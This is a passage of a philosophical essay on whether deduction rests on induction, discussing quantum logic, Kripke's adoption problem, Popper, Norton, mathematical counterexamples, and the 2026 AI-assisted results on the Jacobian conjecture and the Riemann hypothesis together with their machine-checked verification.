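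Most philosophers of physics rejected Putnam's view. One reason is that his "or" doesn't seem to have its ordinary meaning. By the usual truth table, "Q or R" is true only if Q is true or R is true, but in quantum logic "*z*-up or *z*-down" is true of an *x*-up electron although neither half is. Geoffrey Hellman, in *Quantum Logic and Meaning*, argued that if words with the same meaning must have the same truth table, quantum "and" and "or" can't both mean the same as the ordinary words. In that case Putnam had introduced new operations that don't obey the old law, rather than finding an exception to it. The law would still hold for the ordinary operations.

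It is also hard to give up the distributive law without giving up something more basic, because the law follows from the ordinary rules for "and" and "or":

1. The electron is *x*-up.
2. It is *z*-up or *z*-down.
3. Suppose it is *z*-up. Then, by line 1, it is *x*-up and *z*-up.
4. Suppose instead it is *z*-down. Then, by line 1, it is *x*-up and *z*-down.
5. So it is either *x*-up and *z*-up, or *x*-up and *z*-down.

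To block this, quantum logic has to rule out using line 1 while considering the two cases. But detectives, doctors and mathematicians routinely combine what they already know with each case they consider. Boghossian and Wright suspect that this restriction is why many people find Putnam's proposal barely intelligible.

The proposal might still have been worth adopting if it had solved the puzzles. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Gardner argued in 1971 that Putnam's solutions were faulty and that physicists could resolve the paradoxes without changing logic. Even *Quantum Logic and Logical Schizophrenia*, a talk that defends Putnam on other points, describes the claim that quantum logic solves the puzzles as "well-known to be wrong". The simplest alternative is to say that an *x*-up electron has no definite spin along *z* until someone measures it. Before then, it is true only that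 a measurement would give one of two results, and nothing false follows from this by the distributive law.

Quine's own standards support this verdict, since changing the description of the electron disturbs our other beliefs much less than changing the rules for "or". Cook argues in *Logic, counterexamples, and translation* that a counterexample counts against a whole logic rather than a single inference. The best translation of an English sentence into a formula depends partly on the logic one already uses, so someone can respond to the electron example by changing the translation. Putnam's argument therefore failed much as a scientific hypothesis fails, which gives some support to Quine's view that people can weigh proposals to revise logic against evidence.

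### Choosing a logic as scientists choose a theory

The view that logic is less special than philosophers used to think is now called anti-exceptionalism. *Anti‐Exceptionalism about Logic (Part I)* (2024) defines it as the view that logicians justify their theories much as scientists do, using evidence that is at least partly empirical. According to Martin and Hjortland, the traditional reason for thinking otherwise is that people need logic to prove theorems, test scientific theories and conduct debates. These activities therefore seem unable to provide evidence about logic without begging the question.

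Timothy Williamson defends classical logic and Graham Priest defends a logic in which some contradictions are true, but both think logicians should compare whole theories by how well they fit the evidence and by virtues such as strength, simplicity and unifying power. *Logical Abductivism* lists them with JC Beall, Ole Hjortland and Gillian Russell as supporters of this approach, and adds that its supporters haven't settled which facts a logical theory is supposed to explain.

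Martin's *The Epistemology of Logic* (2025) is one of the newest statements of the position. He thinks philosophers should study how logicians actually defend their theories instead of deducing how they must do it from general assumptions about knowledge. On his account, which he calls predictivism, a logic gains support by making successful predictions, explaining things, and fitting other well-supported claims. For example, a logic that counts a certain kind of step as valid predicts that mathematicians will accept proofs that use steps of that kind. If mathematicians reject such proofs, the logic's supporters must explain why.

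Martin also insists that justifying a logical theory is different from justifying an inference, just as justifying the axioms of arithmetic is different from counting accurately. His view therefore helps the inductivist less than it seems to. Logicians may need evidence to decide between classical logic and its rivals, but it doesn't follow that someone who infers that Socrates is mortal needs that evidence too.

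Much of the evidence consists of judgments about examples rather than observations. McGee's election example, in which modus ponens seems to lead from reasonable beliefs to an unreasonable one, is typical. Suppose that Reagan has a 70% chance of winning, Carter 25% and Anderson 5%. Reagan and Anderson are the only Republicans, so the chance that a Republican will win is 75%, and it is certain that if a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But Anderson wins in only one in six of the cases where Reagan loses. So it seems reasonable to have only about 17% confidence in "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will", although it follows by modus ponens from one premise that is certain and another that is 75% likely.

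Defenders of modus ponens usually reply that a valid rule must never lead from truth to falsehood, and that this example contains only likely premises and an unlikely conclusion. When people judge the conclusion, they imagine that Reagan loses and ask who wins. This makes Carter a possible winner again, although the premise that a Republican will win had excluded him. If they kept that premise, only Anderson would be left and the conclusion would be right.

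Some defenders add that "if" has its truth-table meaning. The conclusion then means only that Reagan or Anderson will win, which is 75% likely, the same as the second premise. A drawback of this reading is that it also makes "if Reagan loses, the Moon will fall into the sea" at least 70% likely, because that sentence is true whenever Reagan wins.

Logicians therefore have to choose between restricting modus ponens and accepting an odd account of "if" or of how people judge sentences containing it. They weigh the advantages and disadvantages of each, as anti-exceptionalists say. But McGee could have made the same point with an invented election and invented polls. Boghossian and Wright similarly say that someone who changes their logic because of a logical paradox is responding to an argument, not to sensory evidence. So people can choose a logic by abduction without relying on what they have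 observed.

### Kripke's adoption problem

Saul Kripke attacked Quine and Putnam in lectures in 1974, one of which was published as *The Question of Logic* (Kripke 2024). He objected to the idea that people could adopt a logic as they adopt a scientific hypothesis, by accepting it and seeing what follows. His argument develops the one in Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise.

In one thought experiment, someone whom later writers call Harry has never inferred anything about a particular case from an "all" statement. He believes that all ravens are black. Someone tells him that there is a raven in a dark room, and he says he has no idea what colour it is. A logician then tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances. Harry trusts the logician and accepts this. But the principle is itself a universal statement. To apply it to "all ravens are black", he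 would have to go from "all" to "this one", which he can't do, so he still has no idea what colour the raven is.

So accepting the principle is useless to people who don't already reason in accordance with it and unnecessary for those who do. Romina Birman, then publishing as Romina Padró, named this the adoption problem. Several philosophers have replied to it in the last few years, and Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, classify the replies by which of the argument's assumptions they reject.

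Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, deny that a change of logic has to work through accepting a statement. They think inferring is a skill, like riding a bicycle. Harry can't learn it from a sentence, but a coach could tell him what to infer in one case after another until he does it without help. They see nothing irrational in training oneself to follow a new rule if there was already good reason to accept it. Kripke's supporters answer that a pill might also change how Harry reasons, and ask why coaching is any more rational than the pill.

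Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) argue that the problem affects very few rules. Take the rule that if a particular thing has some property, then something has it. Someone who has never used this rule can accept it as a statement, notice that this piece of paper is white, and conclude that something is white. They need only modus ponens and the ability to apply a general pattern to an example. People who propose changes to logic also almost always want to drop or restrict a rule, as Putnam and McGee did, so Harry's difficulty in *adding* one rarely arises.

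Boghossian and Wright don't accept Kripke's argument as it stands, because they think people can follow a rule without inferring anything from a statement of it. A tennis player who has decided to come to the net after first serves but not second serves doesn't work out what the decision implies before every point. They think Harry's difficulty is instead that the logician has to state the rule using "all", or a word like it, which Harry will understand in whatever limited sense he already gives it. If that sense already commits him to inferring "this raven is black", he has a reason to do so that doesn't come from experience. If it doesn't, the statement can't teach him the new practice, so he can't try the rule out and discover its benefits.

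They conclude that the success of science can't be the *only* justification for rules like this one. The argument works against Quine only if understanding a word can justify an inference, and Williamson's examples of fluent speakers who reject such inferences give some reason to doubt that it can.

Their other argument is more convincing. Suppose a theory predicts that a compass needle will point north, but the needle points south. A physicist who wants to blame modus ponens has to show that reasoning from the theory by modus ponens leads to the false prediction. To show this, she has to use modus ponens, in steps such as "if the theory is right, the needle will point north; suppose the theory is right; so the needle will point north." If she stops trusting the rule, she loses her reason for thinking that the theory made a false prediction, and with it her reason for blaming the rule.

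Joshua Schechter suggested a way round this. If a witness called Fred says that he is unreliable, we can conclude that he is, without trusting him. Either he is unreliable, or he is reliable and his statement is therefore true, which also makes him unreliable. Perhaps we could argue against modus ponens in the same way. Boghossian and Wright reply that Fred's statement is only about Fred, whereas a prediction could fail because of an error in the theory, the compass or the observer. If modus ponens is valid, the false prediction shows that there is an error in one of these, so we can't infer from the validity of modus ponens that it is invalid, as the argument requires.

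They conclude that people can adjust modus ponens and the step from "all" to "this one", but that evidence can't make it rational to abandon either completely. They admit that this doesn't explain how anyone knows the rules are valid.

Nava (2025), in *Adopting an Inference Rule*, allows people more freedom to revise their logic. Suppose Irene, perhaps impressed by McGee, uses modus ponens only with "if" statements that don't contain another "if". She later wants the full rule back, so she accepts this statement of it: for any two sentences, if the first is true and the conditional from the first to the second is true, then the second is true. When she applies this statement to McGee's premises, the complicated conditional appears only in quotation marks, as something she calls true, so her restricted rule can take her to the conclusion in several steps. After enough practice she makes the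 inference in one step, as a chess player eventually sees where a knight can go without reciting the rule.

Nava shows that restrictions like Irene's can go further and still leave her able to learn, and he finds no minimum version of modus ponens that everyone must keep. But he grants that someone with no version of it couldn't learn in this way, and says that no reasonable anti-exceptionalist claimed otherwise. So both sides accept that people must already be using some logic to revise their logic. This is compatible with Quine's claim that any particular rule is open to revision, but much less compatible with the inductivist's claim that people are entitled to deduce only because experience has supported deduction, since they couldn't have used the experience as support without deducing something.

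### Learning that 2 + 2 = 3

Yudkowsky's *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3* (2007) answers a reader who said that his belief in 2 + 2 = 4 was unconditional because he couldn't conceive of a situation that would make it false. Yudkowsky can't either, but he says he can easily imagine a situation that would *convince* him it was false. In that situation, he puts two earplugs next to two others one morning and sees three, although none has disappeared. He gets the same answer when he pictures the sum in his head, uses a pocket calculator and checks Google. He remembers believing that 2 + 2 = 4, and decides that a fault in his brain has raised all the sums in his memory by one, or that somebody has tampered with him.

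He points out that this is the same kind of evidence that convinces him now that 2 + 2 = 4, such as what he sees, what he can picture and what other people say. He thinks a belief that doesn't depend on any such evidence could be right only by luck. A fact can hold unconditionally even if nobody believes it unconditionally.

This is a good description of how someone might lose the belief, but it doesn't follow that they would have evidence against arithmetic. Two is 1 + 1, three is 2 + 1, and four is 3 + 1. So 2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1) = (2 + 1) + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4. To be convinced that the answer is three, Yudkowsky would have to find a mistake in this proof where there isn't one, or be unable to follow it. A reader of his story who can still follow the proof will conclude that something has gone wrong with the man counting the earplugs.

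He considers whether his memory is faulty but not whether his present perception and reasoning are, though that would explain the morning just as well. The earplugs, the mental picture and the calculator's display all reach him through the same mind, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. People know that minds can go wrong like this because they accept absurd things in dreams without noticing.

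Someone who multiplies two seven-digit numbers by hand and gets a different answer from three calculators can assume they made a mistake. The man with the earplugs is in a worse position, because he would need to use his mind to find out which part of it was faulty. Yudkowsky says he would be "very, very, very confused", which seems more reasonable than concluding that 2 + 2 = 3.

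## The view that all reasoning is deductive

Deductivists hold that every good argument is deductive, including the arguments in science that look inductive. They try to reduce induction to deduction, while inductivists try the reverse. If both reductions work equally well, neither can show that one kind of reasoning rests on the other.

### Science without induction

The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known attempt to do without induction. In *Popper's Deductivism*, an excerpt from *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) agreed with Hume that neither logic nor experience can justify induction, but described the problem as a regress instead of a circle. If we learned a principle of induction from experience, we inferred it by induction, so we need a higher principle to justify that inference, and so on without end. Popper thought that concluding only that a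 generalisation is *probably* true didn't help, since we would need a principle for that too.

Popper's solution was that science doesn't need induction. A scientist guesses a theory, by whatever means, and deduces predictions from it. If a prediction is false, so is the theory, by modus tollens. If the prediction is true, the theory has survived a test, and Popper called it "corroborated", which didn't mean it was probably true. John Norton recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper’s Anti-inductivism* (2024) that Popper's model was Einstein's general theory of relativity. It predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, and astronomers could have refuted it during the eclipse of 1919.

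Norton thinks this was the most rigorous response to Hume of its time, but that it fails. Hans Reichenbach objected that the observations that refute a theory are themselves only probable. In 1925, for example, the American physicist Dayton C. Miller reported experiments that contradicted Einstein's special theory of relativity. Einstein agreed that they would refute the theory if they were right, but he thought there was practically no chance of that and said he would happily bet against them. He couldn't use modus tollens to decide whether to give up the theory or distrust the experiments.

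The philosopher Wesley Salmon also objects that Popper gives us no reason to rely on predictions. The hypothesis "all ravens are black until next Tuesday and white from then on" has survived all the same tests as "all ravens are black". If surviving tests is all that a theory can have in its favour, we have no reason to prefer either hypothesis when we predict the colour of ravens on Wednesday. Governments that plan for a warmer climate need a better reason to rely on a forecast than that nobody has refuted it yet.

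Alan Musgrave, who learned his philosophy of science from Popper, tries to fill this gap in *Responses* (2006) by distinguishing a reason for *believing* something from a reason for the thing believed. He says that if we have tried and failed to refute a theory, it is reasonable to believe it for now, even though we haven't shown that it is true or even probable. Most of Popper's followers reject this amendment, but without it their position is hard to distinguish from scepticism.

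### Adding the missing premise

Musgrave also has a general method for turning inductive arguments into deductive ones by supplying their missing premises. *Popper and Hypothetico-deductivism* (Musgrave, 2011) illustrates it with the argument that American cars are better than Japanese cars, so Cadillacs are better than Japanese cars. This is invalid as it stands, but it would be silly to invent a special "automobile logic" in which it is valid. We assume that the speaker left out the premise that Cadillacs are American. Similarly, "Herbert is a bachelor, so he is unhappy" leaves out the premise that bachelors are unhappy, and stating that premise makes it obvious what to object to.

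The argument from "every observed raven has been black" to "the next raven will be black" is also invalid, since the next one could be white. A deductivist can repair it like this:

1. Every observed raven has been black.
2. If every observed raven has been black, the next raven will be black. (**Added premise.**)
3. So the next raven will be black.

This is an instance of modus ponens, so it is valid. But anyone who doubted the original argument will doubt premise 2 to the same degree. Suppose you are certain of premise 1 and, on that basis, 95% confident that the next raven will be black. By the truth table for "if", premise 2 is true if the next raven is black and false if it isn't, so you should be 95% confident in premise 2 as well. Adding premise 2 moves the 5% of doubt from the step between the evidence and the conclusion to the premise itself.

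A more natural premise, "All ravens are the same colour", also makes the argument valid, but it can leave us with more doubt than we started with. A single white raven in a forest nobody has visited would make the premise false, even if the next raven we meet is black.

Musgrave (1999), in *How To Do Without Inductive Logic*, prefers to add general principles about what it is reasonable to believe. An argument might then run: it is reasonable to believe a hypothesis that has survived serious criticism; "all ravens are black" has survived serious criticism; so it is reasonable to believe that all ravens are black. He thinks some arguments of this kind are sound as well as valid, and that this solves the problem of induction. But the conclusion is about what we may believe, and it could be true even if the next raven is white. The principle also needs tightening, or believing that ravens turn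 white next Tuesday will be equally reasonable. Musgrave grants that the principle isn't true by definition, so a follower of Hume can ask what supports it.

It is also doubtful that an inductive argument has one particular premise missing. David Miller (2019), in *A Hoard of Hidden Assumptions*, examines a test that some critical thinking textbooks recommend for finding it. The argument should remain valid when we replace both the proposed premise and the conclusion with their denials. "All ravens are the same colour" fails this test, because ravens could differ in colour and the next one could still be black. Premise 2 passes, but it fails a further condition that the textbooks seem to assume: the denial of the premise mustn't imply the denial of the conclusion by itself. The only statement built just from the original premise and conclusion that meets every condition is "the next raven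 will be black if *and only if* every observed raven has been black". Hardly anyone can have had that in mind, since it implies that if we had ever seen a white raven, the next one wouldn't be black. Miller also proves that there are usually many candidates that are less simple. Deductivists are therefore proposing a way to rewrite the argument rather than discovering what the speaker left unsaid.

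### A fitted line as a chain of deductions

Statistics looks like a harder case for deductivists, because its purpose is to draw conclusions about cases outside a sample. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, a report on how well AI language models write and check proofs, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue in passing that statistics is more deductive than it seems. They describe a Bayesian update as a deduction from the axioms of probability, whereas the limiting-case argument made deduction a special case of reasoning with probabilities. Their main example is linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data.

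Suppose that flats of 20, 40 and 60 square metres in some town rent for €500, €700 and €1,200 a month, and we want to predict the rent of a flat of 50 square metres. We decide to use a straight line, and to choose the line for which the squares of the errors have the smallest total. It then follows by algebra that the line is

rent = 100 + 17.5 × area.

The line misses the three known rents by €50, €100 and €50, and any other line has a larger sum of squared errors. It gives a rent of €975 for 50 square metres. Anyone who accepts the data and the two decisions has to accept this figure.

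However, this deduction shows only that the *method* gives €975. Predicting what the flat will actually cost also requires a bridging premise, which is that the model applies to the real case. Arkoudas and Batzoglou list several assumptions that can supply this premise. The known cases and the new one must be independent draws from the same population, the measurements must mean the same thing in each, and a straight line must be a good enough approximation. With assumptions like these, statisticians can also prove limits on how much worse a fitted model is likely to do on new cases than on its sample. If the assumptions fail, for example because the new flat overlooks the sea and the others overlook a motorway, the prediction is probably wrong even though the algebra is correct.

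Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that the "genuine uncertainty" is in the assumptions, and that this is normal for deduction, since we never learn from logic whether our premises are true. They deny that this uncertainty shows that we need induction. Mathematicians have also doubted some of their starting points, such as Euclid's fifth postulate, and nobody thinks this makes geometry inductive. The comparison has limits, because a mathematician can develop geometry both with and without the postulate, whereas a tenant has to decide whether to believe the prediction. The tenant's reasons for believing it will come mostly from experience with other flats. Arkoudas and Batzoglou take no final position on whether all reasoning is deductive, and claim only that the usual contrast between deduction and induction is less stable than people think.

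### Facts instead of rules

Norton agrees with the deductivists that the search for universal rules of induction has failed, but he doesn't conclude that induction is really deductive. He argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that facts about a particular subject make particular inductions reasonable. For example, Marie Curie examined a few specks of radium chloride and inferred that all radium chloride forms crystals of the same type. The inference was good because nineteenth-century scientists had discovered that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. They had discovered nothing similar about size, so she had no good reason to infer that all samples of radium chloride are specks. Both inferences go from "these samples are like this" to "all samples are like this", so the pattern can't explain why only one of them is good.

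A universal principle such as "nature is uniform" doesn't explain it either. Nature isn't uniform in most respects, and the weaker principle that nature is uniform in *some* respects doesn't settle whether crystal form or crystal size is one of them.

Norton makes the same point with the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. It could continue with the other odd numbers, with the other odd primes (11, 13, 17), or with 2, 7, 7, as in the decimal expansion of 359/2,645. We can't choose without further information. But Galileo found this sequence in the distances that a body falls in successive units of time, and he knew that the ratios between the distances don't depend on the unit. If we double the unit, the odd numbers give 1 + 3, 5 + 7 and 9 + 11, or 4, 12 and 20, which are still in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5. The primes give 4, 12 and 24, in the ratio 1 to 3 to 6. Norton shows that the odd numbers are the only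 continuation that fits this fact.

A deductivist will reply that if we add Galileo's fact as a premise, the continuation follows deductively. Norton accepts that this sometimes happens. But Curie relied on the fact that substances *generally* have one crystal form, and it follows deductively only that all radium chloride has the form she saw unless it is an exception. She took a risk when she dropped that qualification. People take a similar risk when they calculate that something is very probable and then treat it as established.

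Worrall (2010), in *For universal rules, against induction*, objects that Norton's local inductions still depend on general principles, and that Hume's problem returns as soon as someone asks what supports those principles. Norton's *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* says it is fanciful to imagine a regress in which each rule of induction needs a higher rule to justify it, because even one or two steps are strained. A regress of facts is more realistic. Norton (2026), in *small-e empiricism*, says that in a mature science the facts that support inductions have their own inductive support, which ultimately comes from experience.

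Norton's theory describes scientific practice well, but it doesn't fully answer Worrall. Hume could ask why the rule about crystals should hold for the next sample, and then ask the same about any fact Norton offered in support. The theory's practical advantage is that it gives a doubter something specific to investigate. Someone who distrusts the prediction about ravens can study how ravens inherit their colour and how often it varies, whereas nobody would know how to begin investigating whether nature is uniform.

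### Translating in both directions

Magnus (2008), in *Demonstrative Induction and the Skeleton of Inference*, argues that logic gives us no reason to prefer either reduction. Logicians can set up the same logic with many axioms and few rules or with many rules and no axioms, and choose whichever is more convenient. Similarly, we can treat "ravens resemble one another in colour" as a premise or as a rule that lets us infer one raven's colour from that of others. If both versions lead from the same evidence to the same conclusions, they differ only in presentation. Magnus says we can place the risk of an induction in the premises or in the rules, but the risk "cannot be shirked".

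The translation also works the other way whenever a deduction has an uncertain premise. Suppose a detective has ruled out every suspect except the butler. She can deduce that the butler did it from the premise that one of her suspects did. Or she can leave out that premise and say that her evidence makes the butler's guilt very likely. If an unknown burglar did it, she is wrong either way, for the same reason. Mill translated in this direction when he replaced "all men are mortal" with the deaths of John, Thomas and the rest. A deductivist can reverse the translation by restoring the general premise.

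Calling an argument deductive or inductive therefore does little to show how far to trust it. A valid argument with a premise that is as likely to be false as true may deserve much less confidence than an induction from a large and varied sample. Goddu (2002), in *The 'Most Important and Fundamental' Distinction in Logic*, would drop the labels, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article recommends. Goddu adds that how much support a conclusion needs depends on the purpose. The same evidence can be strong enough for a civil court to find against someone but too weak for a criminal court to convict.

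The translations also count against the inductivist. If rewriting a deduction as an induction showed that deduction rests on induction, then rewriting the raven argument with premise 2 would show that induction rests on deduction. Carroll's regress gives deductivists a small advantage, because even someone who turns every rule of induction into a premise still needs a deductive rule such as modus ponens.

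The translations leave out one real difference, between checking whether an argument is valid and deciding whether to believe its premises. As with the Socrates syllogism, we can check validity without knowing whether the premises are true. We have to know what the logical words mean, and Norton points out that even "some" can vary, since "some voters disapprove" usually suggests more than one voter. But a person who has never seen a bird can confirm that the repaired raven argument is valid, though they would have to find out something about ravens to decide whether to believe premise 2.

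## What mathematics shows about proofs and checked cases

Mathematicians can often study a question both by checking cases and by looking for a proof. If deduction were only very reliable induction, a long enough run of successful cases should be nearly as good as a proof.

### Patterns that held and then failed

In 1919 the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya conjectured that, for every whole number n greater than 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately. For example, 8 (2 × 2 × 2) has three prime factors and 6 (2 × 3) has two. Of the numbers from 1 to 8, five have an odd number of prime factors (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8) and three have an even number (4, 6 and 1, which has none).

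Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture is false by showing that a counterexample must exist, though he didn't find one. In 1980 Minoru Tanaka established that the smallest counterexample is 906,150,257. So the pattern holds for 906,150,255 consecutive numbers, starting from 2, before it fails.

How much should such a run be worth if cases are all we have? Suppose that every proportion of successes was equally likely at the start, which is the assumption that gave 4/11 in the earlier urn example. After *n* successes and no failures, the chance that the next *m* cases all succeed is

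(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

On this assumption, just before Pólya's pattern breaks, the chance of a failure at the next number is one in 906,150,257. But the chance that the run will double in length is only about even, and the chance that the pattern will hold for *m* more numbers falls towards zero as *m* grows. So no finite run makes it at all likely that the pattern has no exceptions. Someone who thought from the start that it might well have none would have become almost certain of this false conclusion.

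A pattern in the prime numbers holds for much longer before it fails. Carl Friedrich Gauss's estimate of the number of primes up to *x*, written li(*x*), is the area under the curve 1/ln *t* up to *x*, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a million it gives 78,628, while the true count is 78,498. For a billion it is about 1,700 too high. It is too high for every *x* that anyone has checked, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the true count rises above the estimate and falls below it again infinitely often. Calculations suggest that the count first exceeds the estimate near 10³¹⁶.

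The estimate is too high on average by about √*x* / ln *x*. Around that average, the error rises and falls as the sum of infinitely many waves, which mostly cancel out. Littlewood showed that the waves occasionally reinforce one another enough to outweigh the bias. But the effect he could guarantee grows only with ln ln ln *x*, which is about 1.3 at 10¹⁹ and still below 2 at 10³¹⁶. All the numbers that people have checked are too small to be representative for this question.

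Littlewood also didn't need to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. This conjecture from 1859 implies a limit on the size of those waves. If it is false, the result follows from earlier work by Erhard Schmidt, and if it is true, the result follows from a new argument of Littlewood's.

### The record of proof as a method

The proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² is a line of algebra and a check that 1 = 1². It shows that the pattern can't fail at *n* + 1 unless it has already failed at *n*, so there can't be a first failure. In Pólya's run of successes, no success gave a reason why the next number should succeed too.

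An inductivist can say that this compares the wrong things, because the evidence for a theorem is the record of proof as a method, not the run of cases that fall under the theorem. People have been proving theorems on many subjects for more than two thousand years, and counterexamples to carefully checked theorems have almost never turned up. Checking cases has a worse record, partly because of the Pólya and Littlewood examples. So people have learned from experience to trust proofs more than checked cases.

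This explains well why someone who can't follow a proof should trust it. But someone who follows the algebra about odd numbers can believe the result for a reason that doesn't depend on whether other theorems have held up.

It is also hard to see how experience alone could have established the track record of proof. A theorem about all whole numbers covers infinitely many cases, and people have checked only finitely many of them. A false conjecture can also hold in many checked cases, as Pólya's did. Mathematicians count an old theorem as a success mostly because they have gone through its proof again or found another one. Experience does show that when two proofs from the same axioms contradict each other, somebody usually finds a wrong step in one of them, but this is mostly evidence about the people who write proofs.

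### One conjecture refuted and another proved

In 2026 mathematicians settled two famous conjectures that had a lot of partial evidence in their favour. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps built from polynomials, such as the one that takes (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). This map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches or shrinks areas near each point, is 1 everywhere. Another polynomial map, from (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*), undoes it. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) states the conjecture for any number of variables, as the claim that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its determinant is a constant other than zero. Mathematicians had proved this for all maps of degree at most 2, and for maps in two variables of degree up to 100.

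The Jacobian conjecture is false. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables that he found with the company's model Claude Fable. Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms it with Isabelle, a proof-checking program.

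The Riemann hypothesis turned out to be true. It says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. By 2021, David Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed this for more than 12 trillion zeros. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the conclusion didn't surprise mathematicians, who had widely assumed it for decades.

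Mathematicians who had expected both the Riemann hypothesis and the Jacobian conjecture to hold were therefore right only about the first. Partial evidence can be a good reason to believe a mathematical statement, as it was for the Riemann hypothesis. But the Jacobian conjecture also had partial evidence, and one counterexample disproved it.

The proof also affected other results. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* mentions that many proofs work only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. For example, Stanley Skewes showed in 1933 that *if* it is true, the number of primes up to *x* first overtakes li(*x*) before *x* reaches e^(e^(e^79)). His argument was valid in 1933, but nobody knew it was sound until 2026.

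### Probabilities for unproved statements

Standard probability theory doesn't help much in deciding how confident someone should have been in the Riemann hypothesis in 2020, because it assigns probability 1 to everything that follows from the axioms, even if nobody has proved it yet. By that standard, anyone who was only 95% sure was making a mistake.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, described a method that assigns more useful probabilities. It works like a betting market in which a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so the share's price serves as the statement's probability. One program proves theorems from the axioms and outputs each one as it goes. The traders are also programs, which buy and sell according to patterns in the statements. The method sets prices so that no efficient trader that risks only a limited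 amount can make unlimited gains. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can set such prices, though far too slowly for practical use.

If no efficient trader can find a pattern in a sequence of digits of π far beyond those anyone has calculated, the price of "this digit is 7" settles near ten cents, because traders could profit from any lasting departure from that price. If an efficient trader can exploit a pattern, the prices come to reflect it, often long before anyone proves it. The prices could still be wrong about the first exception to a pattern like Pólya's.

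This is a precise model of inductive confidence in mathematics, but it doesn't reduce deduction to induction, because the method needs a theorem-prover to settle the bets.

### Mistakes in proofs

The performance reading, on which people trust a deduction because of the reasoner's track record, has better support than the idea that a proof is a long run of cases. The standard example is Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map. Kempe considered adding a country to a map already coloured with four colours. To free a colour for it, he swapped two colours, say red and green, throughout a connected chain of red and green countries. If the new country had five neighbours, he sometimes needed two such swaps. Either swap alone keeps the colouring valid, but in 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which making both gives two neighbouring countries the same colour.

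Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer, so no map could have been a counterexample to Kempe's conclusion. Heawood found the error in Kempe's proof by examining one of its steps, but mathematicians could have coloured maps for ever without learning that the proof was wrong.

Experts can make mistakes in shorter calculations too. For example, a physicist and an AI model might get different answers to the same problem, and the mistake might turn out to be the physicist's.

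Someone who can't do such calculations has to rely on track records, and if this kept happening, they would have a reason to trust the model more and the physicist less. But the model's answer would be right because it followed from the statement of the problem, not because of the model's record.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves to trust

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoids the kind of mistake Kempe made because a computer has checked every step. He released it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can verify. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he called the code "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". He has said that he doesn't yet fully understand the parts Claude worked out.

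Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted a list of four questions to ask about a proof like this, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

- Does the formal statement say the same thing as the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the statement it is supposed to prove?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

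The kernel is the small program that checks the steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that Lean has had bugs, but points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that different versions are unlikely to share a bug. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, ran several checkers on the proof and certified both the statement and the proof as correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. (Those proofs need assumptions of their own, as Löb's theorem would lead one to expect.)

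The hardware could also fail, for example if a stray particle changed a value in a computer's memory. Repeating the check on other machines makes it very unlikely that such an accident explains the result.

Computers can't fully settle Buzzard's question about the statement, because somebody has to decide whether the formal definitions match what mathematicians mean. In Lean, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0 in the whole numbers from 0 up, because they include no negatives. Someone who forgot this could prove a theorem that looks like an important result but means something else. The function in the Riemann hypothesis has no value at 1, but Lean requires it to have one everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary value there and excludes that point from its version of the hypothesis.

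Inductivists are right about a good deal, because our reasons for trusting kernels and hardware come from experience. Hardly anyone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because of this proof has followed the argument. They rely on the track records of Lean and of the people who checked the statement. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. That much doubt makes sense about 17 million lines of unfamiliar code. It would be strange to have that much doubt about modus ponens, because Maynard should then have been no more than 99% sure of Pythagoras's theorem.

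### Security proofs and unbroken codes

In pure mathematics, a proof settles the question if its steps and its statement are right. Cryptographers also prove theorems, but they want to know whether a real system will keep a secret, and their proofs usually leave much of that question to be answered by experience.

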